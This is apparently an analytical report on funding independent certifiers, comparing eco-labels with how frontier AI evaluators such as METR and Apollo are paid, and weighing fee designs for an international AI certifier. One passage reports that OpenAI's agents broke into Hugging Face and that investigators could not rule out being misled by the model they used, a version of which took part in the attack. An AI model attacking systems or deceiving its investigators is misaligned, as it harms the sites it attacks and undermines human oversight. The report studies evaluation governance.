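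The evidence on wildlife is more encouraging. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.3 million photographs from automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions, seven of them certified, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded more mammals in the certified concessions, and the difference was greatest for large species, including forest elephants and gorillas. Certified companies are supposed to close old logging roads and control hunting, which would explain the difference. But the researchers had no comparable earlier photographs, so some of the difference may have existed before certification.

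### Does separating the roles contain the conflict?

Separating standard-setting from certification prevents one simple kind of abuse. The MSC can't promise a fishery a pass in return for future royalties, because it doesn't issue the certificate, and a certifier can't rewrite the standard to suit its client. But standard-setters and certifiers both earn more if producers remain certified, so a standard-setter has little financial reason to correct lenient certification.

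The layers are also not fully separate, because the FSC owns ASI, the body that accredits its certifiers. ASI charges fixed or hourly rates, so it earns no bonus for approving a certifier, but if it suspended enough certifiers to shrink the system, the FSC would lose fees. ASI also accredits certifiers for the MSC, which doesn't own it, so accreditation is more independent in the MSC's system.

The MSC handles its royalties through a subsidiary, whose own board oversees licensing and fees (MSC, 2025). In March 2026, however, three of that board's five members were also MSC trustees and a fourth was the MSC's chief executive, so the people responsible for the standard know what the label earns.

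None of the studies compares certifiers chosen by producers with certifiers assigned by others, so nobody knows how much of the trouble comes from payment. The Faroese scores fit that explanation best. Assigning certifiers at random might have helped there, but it would not have changed the rule that let the hake certifier disregard new evidence, a standard that permits trawling, or the two councils' interest in growth.

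The MSC could reduce that interest by fixing its budget in advance, much as Congress fixes the FDA's income from drug companies. To raise £35 million in royalties, it would charge about £23 a tonne if 1.5 million tonnes of seafood carried the label, and £17.50 if two million did. Certifying more fisheries would then lower the royalty per tonne without increasing the MSC's income. Losing fisheries would raise it, so the companies that pay royalties might still lobby for a standard that most fisheries could meet.

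## Who pays for independent evaluation of frontier AI now

Fisheries that want a label choose among accredited certifiers, who all work to a published standard. Frontier AI has no such system yet. The outside groups that test the most capable models are mostly small nonprofits. They told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that there are no common standards for how they work with developers or what their reports include.

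An evaluator typically gives a model questions or tasks and studies its responses. Some evaluations measure dangerous skills such as hacking, others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some examine a company's safety procedures. The developer then decides whether to add safeguards, delay the model or release it. Since the evaluator doesn't grant a licence, it can't charge a fee for approval, but it may still want the developer to invite it back.

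### Whether to take developers' money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known evaluators, accepts no funding from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. METR now refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that it was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

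Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, believes evaluators should be paid. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work. It rejects any contract in which payment depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it.

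According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, the research nonprofit charges developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise private companies. But it caps fees from for-profit developers at 10% of its yearly revenue, so to accept $1 million from them, it needs at least $9 million from elsewhere. The cap protects FAR.AI if a developer stops hiring it, but if every evaluator followed this rule, donors or governments would have to pay nine-tenths of evaluators' costs.

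FAR.AI's point about subsidies is a reasonable objection to METR's policy. When METR tests a model for free, its donors pay for work that a company with a huge valuation could easily afford. METR's supporters might answer that they are buying information for the public, which would be less valuable if the developer had paid for it.

METR, at least, does not seem to need developers' fees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Barnes said METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, so its costs rise with the salaries those companies offer. Donors may give less to lesser-known evaluators.

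Apollo also had philanthropic support, including a grant of about $2.2 million that Open Philanthropy recommended. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It has raised money from investors and set up a team to build tools for monitoring AI agents. It will offer these tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Philanthropy will still pay for some of its research and governance work. One of its three board seats is for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

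If Apollo sells monitoring tools to a developer whose models it evaluates, it will be in a similar position to the accounting firms that earned more from consulting than from audits. Its published norms rule out outside grants and investments from such a developer but don't mention product sales. Apollo's product team is separate from its researchers, which may help, but Apollo would still lose the income if a critical evaluation upset the customer.

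### What OpenAI's credits bought

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators needed AI to help read about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, most of them extremely long.

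Credits are probably less tempting than cash because METR can't use them to pay salaries. They were also worth only about 0.6% of the $71 million METR had recently raised, so it could have bought them itself.

OpenAI also gave the investigators access that an ordinary customer probably could not have bought. It let them process up to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, ten times the original limit, and use a version of its model without the filters that block some work on hacking. METR called this version crucial. If METR had paid for its credits, that would have removed the most visible subsidy, but METR would have depended on OpenAI's cooperation just as much.

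METR acknowledges that its dependence on developers influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting its report, although it stands by its conclusions. It needs good working relationships with developers, and it worried that the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship" with AI companies.

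The earlier model of a certifier's incentives can describe this if *V*, the value of keeping the client, includes more than fees. METR earns nothing from OpenAI, but it would lose access to unreleased models if OpenAI stopped working with it, and an evaluator with nothing to evaluate might struggle to keep its donors. Refusing money therefore reduces *V* but does not make it zero.

Payment in kind can be worse than cash in one respect, because it limits what investigators can buy. The credits paid only for OpenAI's own models, and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). With $400,000 in cash, they could have paid for a competitor's model to check the model's work, but only if OpenAI had let the competitor's model read the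 records.

### Developers also ration time

In Gujarat, factories paid auditors less than a proper audit cost. Frontier developers may also prevent thorough evaluations by giving evaluators too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate the Astra model in five business days before its release. It narrowed its work to fit that schedule, then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to NPR.

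Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and Apollo's first independent mission director, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. More funding would let evaluators hire staff and prepare tests in advance, but it would not oblige developers to give them more time.

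AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and the conditions under which they worked. Outsiders know how little time SecureBio had because SecureBio disclosed it. The standard seems useful for making such information public, but a developer that dislikes these disclosures can choose an evaluator that hasn't adopted the standard.

### Who pays the embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's staff will have access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values.

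Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and justifies this by the importance and urgency of the work. It concedes that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC. A pool would end direct payment, but Anthropic did not say in its statement who would then choose the evaluators. If each developer still chose its own, it could continue to favour those it found easiest to work with.

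Accenture already has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR reports that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this possible conflict of interest. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but that would do little to protect its independence if the other arrangement were worth much more.

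METR and other nonprofits are discussing a trial of some elements of embedded evaluation at Anthropic, using their own money. If the trial goes ahead, paid and unpaid evaluators would examine the same company, somewhat as S&P and Moody's rated the same bonds when only one of them charged issuers. A consistent difference in how critical the evaluators' reports were would be evidence about whether payment affects evaluations. But the comparison would be less clean than the one between the rating agencies, because the groups of evaluators would probably differ in expertise and access.

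OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its evaluators in October and had not announced the terms. Around the same time, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to employees, so an evaluation would suffer if staff became afraid to talk to them, no matter who was paying for it.

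The companies have also bargained over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

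Developers have a legitimate reason for some control, because an embedded evaluator might take trade secrets to a competitor. But a developer that can block reports could let only favourable ones appear, as bond issuers can with ratings. Requiring disclosure that an evaluation took place, even if the developer blocked or redacted the report, would reduce this problem without revealing secrets.

One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems sensible for individuals. If it applied to whole firms, however, an evaluator paid by its host could have only one client at a time, the highest possible payer concentration. In the earlier calculation for a verifier that cares only about profit, such a firm would never fail a model if the client could switch to a more lenient evaluator, however likely the government was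 to catch it. An evaluator funded by donors would lose much less if the client replaced it.

### What California's new law allows

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how private AI auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). No company has to hire one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the IVO can't accept terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result.

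This rules out approval fees, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire a different IVO the next year. The law also doesn't require companies to publish every assessment they commission, a requirement Bolton and colleagues recommended for credit ratings, so a company could hire several IVOs and publicise only the best report.

A market rate may be too low to pay for a good test, as it was for audits in Gujarat. The agency could prevent this by interpreting "reasonable" to mean enough for a thorough assessment.

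IVOs must be independent of the companies they assess in their operations and management, and must keep financial relationships from affecting their judgement. But the law does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client, or expressly forbid an IVO to sell other services to a company it assesses. By contrast, FAR.AI limits its income from developers as a group, and European law sets a less precise limit on how much of a ship classification society's income may come from one client. The agency could add rules on both matters when it writes its criteria, with input from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts.

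The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Grounds include conflicts of interest that impair its independence, false statements in its reports, and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding. These powers resemble an accreditor's. As with the carbon board, the agency may find it easier to check an IVO's paperwork than to check whether the IVO judged a model correctly.

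Before passing the bill, legislators dropped two provisions that would have created different incentives. Under the first, courts hearing lawsuits over injury or property damage would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The second would have let the state charge IVOs fees to cover the cost of supervising them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

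Weil's criticism that certification would shield developers from lawsuits therefore applies much less to the law that passed. Developers have less to gain from a lenient IVO, but they also have less reason to hire any IVO at all. The law doesn't let the state charge IVOs for supervision and provides no money for it, so the quality of supervision will depend on California's ordinary budget.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and a second law that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Their support could mean they expect the rules to be easy to follow, or they want certificates that customers will trust. The framework is voluntary (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), so supporting it placed little burden on them in either case.

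### Federal plans and public experts

Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page document does not specify how the reviews should work, and CNBC reports that funding is also unresolved. Unless the government provides money or appoints the auditors, the companies will presumably choose and pay them.

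In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring IVOs into federal law. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI supports its IVO provision. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping" their models. Weil sees the same danger but has less confidence that a licensing authority would prevent it. Lawmakers in Virginia and in Connecticut, which has a pilot scheme, have also taken steps towards using IVOs.

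The table compares the main arrangements. The last column matters because a developer that must pay may still be able to replace the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessments | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR's donors, while the developer provides free credits | The developer can end its access |
| Anthropic's embedded team | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, but the terms are not public |
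| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Normally the developer | The developer can hire another IVO, and the state can end a designation |
| White House accord | Probably each company | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU scientific panel | Public authorities | Not the developer, though the cost of computing is unsettled | Not the developer |

Public bodies don't take fees from the developers they evaluate. Britain's AI Security Institute argues that tests by governments or other third parties carry more weight because the testers are free of conflicts of interest, including when they decide which risks to examine. This matters because a developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can leave out whatever it expects to do badly on. But the institute also hopes evaluators will be "a constructive partner" to developers. A government that wants a successful AI industry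 may also have reasons to be lenient, as the American seabed regulator seems to have.

The European Union has most clearly separated the selection of evaluators from their payment. On 1 June 2026, it established a scientific panel of 60 independent experts under its AI Act. At least 80% must come from the EU and the associated countries of the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, and no more than three can come from any one country. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert that allows the European Commission to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to TNW.

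These powers address the problem that METR faced at OpenAI, because the panel can get information about a company without staying on good terms with it. But the panel can only issue warnings, and does not replace routine testing of each new model. According to NPR, the AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers hire outside evaluators. The EU also has not settled who would pay for the computing if the panel's experts had to read records as long as those from the Hugging Face attack.

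## Could developer fees fund an international AI certifier?

Many more governments than the EU has would have to agree on how to fund a worldwide AI certifier. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Norway and Finland started the initiative. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026). The initiative's three main demands, as summarised in *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (Diario de Pernambuco, 2026), do not cover who would pay for the body.

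Several other proposals would charge the developers.

### What developers might pay

Curl's estimate of about $10 million a year is slightly too high even on his own figures, because 45 payments of $200,000 come to $9 million. The bigger problem is that a certifier would cost far more than that. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 existing organisations and estimated that an international body enforcing AI standards would need $50 million to $500 million a year. Audit fees would cover 18% of the lower figure and less than 2% of the higher one.

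The fee also looks too low for testing a frontier model. Curl cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that AI audits can cost companies hundreds of thousands of dollars. That may be enough to check a company's procedures, but when METR investigated OpenAI's agents, the computing credits it used were alone worth twice Curl's fee.

Staff would cost much more. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear energy. By its rough estimate, a public body auditing advanced AI in a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff, and a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. For example, 250 people at $300,000 each would cost $75 million a year, and $25 million for computing would bring the total to $100 million. Curl's 45 companies would then owe about $2.2 million each. If only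 five frontier developers paid, they would owe $20 million each.

Large developers could probably afford to fund an international certifier. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10–50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Five such companies would provide $50–250 million. The fund's income would grow as the industry invested more, but a developer that rented its data centres would have little capital spending of its own and might pay too little. A charge based on the computing power each developer uses would avoid this problem.

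Under this plan, the fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors, and would replace them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding. The plan doesn't require companies to join, so a developer that disliked the assessments could stop contributing.

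In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up, and the industry would provide most of the money so that it could afford leading experts and enough computing. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the American market, and the rule could cover foreign models too. Hassabis hopes this would lead to shared international standards.

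His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and is funded by them. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and OpenAI's called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency with the power, from the start, to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency could also charge fees. ControlAI, a campaign group, suggests funding an American AI regulator by charging the companies it regulates, as the FDA does. But FINRA and the FDA both collect fees from many companies, which a frontier AI certifier could not do.

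### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states by checking whether each state's AI rules meet international standards and whether the state can enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified states, and might also stop selling them specialised chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that supervision is inadequate.

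An international body that certifies governments would have no service to sell to most developers, though national regulators could charge developers and pass on a share of the fees. If the body charged governments for certificates, it would earn more by approving them, and a large state could do it more harm than a developer could. Membership dues might be enough to fund it, since auditing governments should cost less than testing every new model.

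The organisation could earn fees from an optional service that Trager and colleagues suggest, which is monitoring AI companies for states that lack a capable regulator. But they expect the countries with the most advanced developers to do this work themselves, partly because international inspectors might learn technical secrets that could spread. Most of the fees would therefore come from countries with few frontier developers.

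The service would also create a conflict of interest. Trager and colleagues think the organisation might find it cheaper to certify states that used its monitoring, presumably because it would already know how their companies were supervised. But it would be judging its own work. If it refused one of these states a certificate because of poor monitoring, it would be admitting that its own staff had done a bad job.

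If the international body certified states, each country would still have to decide who pays for testing models. A national regulator might depend on one or two large developers for its fees, so the international body would need to examine each regulator's funding as well as its rules.

### If one of five developers stops paying

A certifier with a budget of *B* that loses a share *s* of its income for *t* years needs a reserve of

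*Reserve = B × s × t*

if its costs stay the same. The table applies this to a $100 million certifier that wants to survive a two-year gap, which might be long enough to find new income or win a lawsuit over unpaid fees.

| Who pays | Each payer's yearly charge | Income lost | Reserve for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal payers, one leaves | $20 million | 20% | $40 million |
| Five equal payers, three leave | $20 million | 60% | $120 million |
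| 45 equal payers, one leaves | $2.2 million | 2.2% | $4.4 million |
| 5,000 equal payers, one leaves | $20,000 | 0.02% | $40,000 |

The certifier could plausibly build a reserve of $40 million, which equals about five months' spending. WIPO aims to hold about six months' worth. A 10% surcharge on the five developers would raise the money in four years, though the certifier would be vulnerable until then. It might save some money by no longer testing the departed company's models, but the public would still want them tested if the company kept releasing them.

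Three developers from the same country might all stop paying at once if their government withdrew from the scheme, and the certifier would then need a reserve larger than its yearly budget. Having 5,000 payers would not help much if 3,000 of them were in that country. Having many payers protects a certifier when individual companies leave, but it needs payers spread across countries to withstand a government's withdrawal.

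Equal fees would also be hard on small companies, but fees based on ability to pay would make the certifier depend on a few large developers. If the five largest of 45 developers paid $16 million each and the other 40 paid $500,000 each, the total would still be $100 million, but losing one large developer would cost the certifier 16% of its income. If only five companies paid, in equal shares, losing one would cost it 20%.

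A certifier could find thousands of payers by charging companies that use AI. The board that oversees American auditors takes its money from listed companies and brokers rather than from the audit firms it inspects. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this board as a model for funding AI evaluation. It proposes charging frontier developers first, because they create the risks and profit from them, and later adding companies that deploy AI. Charging developers is probably fairer, but charging deployers as well would make the certifier less dependent on any one developer.

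Mixing fees with dues would help too. Suppose that five developers provide half of the $100 million in equal shares and member states provide the other half, with the largest state paying 22% of the dues, as at the UN. Losing one developer would cost the certifier $10 million, and losing the largest state would cost it $11 million in dues. But if that state left and the three developers based there stopped paying, the certifier would lose $41 million.

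A large gift at the start could protect the certifier from later threats. *An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, 2026), an open letter, asks Anthropic to put about $1 billion in escrow for an international verification agency, to be released only after a certain number of other contributors had joined. Without interest, $1 billion would cover a $100 million annual budget for ten years. To run indefinitely on a 4% return, the agency would need $2.5 billion, or $500 million from each of five developers.

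A developer can't threaten to withhold money it has irrevocably given, but it can set conditions before giving it, and the money may run out. Meta funded its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further payments. The open letter also proposes making contribution a condition of recognition as a legitimate frontier developer, and offering contributors "a hand in writing the rules". These terms might persuade developers to pay, but they would give them the kind of influence that critics of fees fear.

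### Five ways to charge

How a certifier collects its $100 million affects whom it has to please. The table assumes that the certifier's certificates matter to at least some governments or customers.

| Method | Who can threaten the certifier? | Does approval raise income? | What happens if a major state stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per certificate | Developers that can do without a certificate or get one elsewhere | Yes | Its developers apply only if they need the certificate abroad |
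| Fee per application, whatever the result | Developers that can apply less often or elsewhere | No, but a refusal may bring a second application | Its developers apply only if they need the certificate abroad |
| Fixed yearly charge | Developers that can avoid the charge, and the states that set it | No, if developers without certificates must also pay | Fewer developers pay, unless the charge also covers foreign sellers |
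| Pool run by a third party | Whoever controls the pool's income or its choice of certifiers | No | The pool shrinks and can pay for fewer tests |
| Collection by states | Governments that can pay late, cut the charge or leave | No, if the charge does not depend on certificates | Other states can charge its developers for sales in their own markets |

Suppose that developers submit 20 models a year and the certifier expects to approve 16. If it charged only for certificates, it would need $6.25 million for each one to cover a $100 million budget, so each extra refusal would cost it more than 6% of that budget. If it charged for every application instead, the fee would be $5 million and it would lose nothing by refusing. It might even gain, because the developer would pay again after fixing the model. To prevent this, one fee could cover any retests within a fixed period.

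A fee per application also gives developers a reason to apply less often. A company might describe a new model as a small update to one that had already passed. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation should cover only the version tested, and their proposed charges take account of important changes to a model. The certifier would then have to decide which changes were important, and would earn more if it counted more changes as important.

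A fixed yearly charge avoids these problems if every company above some threshold must pay it, whether or not it has a certificate. If the budget is also fixed, exempting one of the five payers would raise the charge for the other four, so they would have good reason to oppose the exemption. But all five would also have reason to press for a smaller budget.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate pool. A law would require companies to pay in advance, based on how much work their models needed. A fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. The money would pay for tests, repeat tests, new methods, public reports and administration. Another public body would approve the budget and fees. The administrator would have its own governing board but belong to the same organisation that decides which evaluators qualify,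 so an industry that captured the parent organisation might gain influence over both the administrator and the decisions about who qualifies.

Their design is for a single country whose courts can make companies pay. The American auditing board can take legal action against companies that don't pay its fees. An international pool would need its member states to pass similar laws, so it would depend on them even if they contributed no money.

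States could also collect the charge themselves. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a levy on the revenue of all companies that offer AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. The money would support European culture, but a similar levy could fund a certifier. If developers earned $50 billion a year in the participating countries, a levy of 0.2% would raise $100 million. Developers would be unlikely to leave those markets over so small a charge.

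A state that collects the levy can keep it, so the certifier might have trouble getting paid, as the UN does with unpaid dues. Members could reduce this risk by having developers pay the certifier directly and having national courts enforce the debt.

### If the United States or China stays out

Neither country had signed the September statement when it appeared. Britain, France and Italy hadn't either, according to Diario de Pernambuco, although the statement remained open to new signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. American developers don't necessarily share their government's view. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI supported a US-led global body that would include China.

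Suppose three of the five largest developers are American. If each country charged only the developers based there, a certifier without the United States would lose $60 million of its $100 million. If members instead charged developers for sales in their markets, the certifier could still collect from all five. So if the participating markets are large, funding is a smaller obstacle than it first appears.

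Access to the models is harder to replace. The United States could forbid its developers to show unreleased models to a foreign body, and might have legitimate security reasons. The certifier would still have enough money to test American models, but could examine them only after release, as an ordinary customer would. Its members could ban the sale of uncertified models, but that would deprive their own companies of some of the best AI systems, so they might give in before the United States did.

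Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major players could begin such a scheme and use trade restrictions to persuade others to join. This might work if the founding group included a country whose trade other states depended on. They would make trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that states would not have to agree on a new punishment for each violation. But the longer report warns that the departure of a key state could start a cascade in which these restrictions weakened or the whole agreement collapsed. A certifier that relied on fees would then lose customers, because fewer markets would require its certificate.

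The United States could also create a competing certifier. If a body like the one Hassabis proposed tested every model sold in America, developers might ask other countries to accept its results instead of requiring a second test. That would save money and expert time, but the companies it tested would fund the American body, and the government supervising it would want them to succeed. An international certifier could still repeat some of the American body's tests. A law that requires independent audits, such as the one Illinois passed in July 2026, could bring an international certifier more work, but only if the state accepted its audits.

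### Experts, access and rare disasters

A developer that pays a certifier may also try to hire the certifier's staff. If competition for experts raised the salaries of the 250 employees in the earlier example by 25%, the certifier would need another $18.75 million a year, nearly as much as it would lose if one of its five payers left. Developers could weaken the certifier this way without intending to. If its charges were fixed for five years, it might have to drop tests or lose staff, so the charges should probably rise automatically with pay in the industry.

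The certifier could also bar staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, but some experts would then refuse to work for it. Higher pay during that period would help, but would add to the certifier's costs. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies for busy periods. This would give the bodies skills quickly, though many of the experts might have worked for a developer or hope to.

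Developers' control over access could be a bigger problem than their control over funding. Stein and colleagues think that the most sensitive tests require access to a model's internal workings, or at least more access than an ordinary user gets. A fee schedule can't guarantee that access. Hassabis proposes that developers share their models for up to 30 days before release, about as long as the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard says an evaluation often needs. But "up to 30 days" would also allow a developer to provide only five. A law could set a minimum period, and the certifier could refuse to begin that period until it had everything it needed.

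Catastrophes may be too rare to reveal that a certifier is lenient, so governments could partly rely on repeat tests instead. If a full test cost $3 million, testing 20 models would cost $60 million, and repeating a random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, would add $12 million. Kalkar and colleagues propose protecting the money for repeat tests so that neither the companies that pay nor the original evaluators could block them. Repeat tests should catch an evaluator who skipped work or invented results, but two careful teams might both miss a danger that nobody yet knew how to test for.

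Governments may be tempted to cut funding for repeat tests if nothing goes wrong for several years. Gujarat never adopted back-checks permanently, even though polluted water is much easier to notice than a dangerous ability in an AI model. Writing a minimum share of the budget for repeat tests into the treaty might help, because members would find the treaty harder to change than a yearly budget.

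### How each side would design it

People who think that fees make an agency independent can argue that five payers are less dangerous than they look, because a payer has leverage only if it can stop paying. A company that supplies a fifth of a town's taxes can't withhold them just because it failed a fire inspection. It might threaten to leave the town, but a frontier developer can't easily leave every large market at once. On this view, the certifier should charge every frontier developer a fixed amount each year, make the charge a legal debt in many countries and build up a reserve. It could then keep paying its staff even if it offended both the United States and China in the same year. However, The Metals Company's attempt to get permission from a more willing regulator suggests that a company may be able to bypass an international body if one powerful government helps it.

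Critics can reply that the five developers would still have influence even if none could refuse to pay. They could easily coordinate, would share an interest in low charges and short tests, and could lobby governments together whenever the charge came up for review, as drug companies bargain over the FDA's fees. Thousands of companies that use AI would find it harder to organise, so critics might prefer to charge them, or to rely on taxpayers. But these companies also want the latest models quickly and cheaply, so they would not always favour strict tests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, combines money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps its scientific reviewers separate from both. If a certifier had similar mixed funding, neither governments nor developers could as easily weaken it by withholding money.

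People whose main concern is who chooses the certifier could accept developers paying the whole cost. They might not need a lottery, because a single public body could test the few models that reach the frontier each year. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in concentrated industries with serious risks, although their study did not measure whether this made the audits better. If every major market required this body's approval, developers could not turn to another certifier after a refusal, so the body would not risk losing fees by rejecting a doubtful model.

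Even with several certifiers and a lottery, developers might still find ways to choose their evaluator. A developer could give one evaluator everything it asked for and keep another waiting for weeks, until the board began sending the first one to get tests finished on time. The law would have to require developers to give every assigned evaluator the same access by the same deadline, and penalise them for delays. If governments with leading AI companies controlled appointments to the board, they could also choose people who would go easy on those companies, even if the companies had no say in who tested their models.
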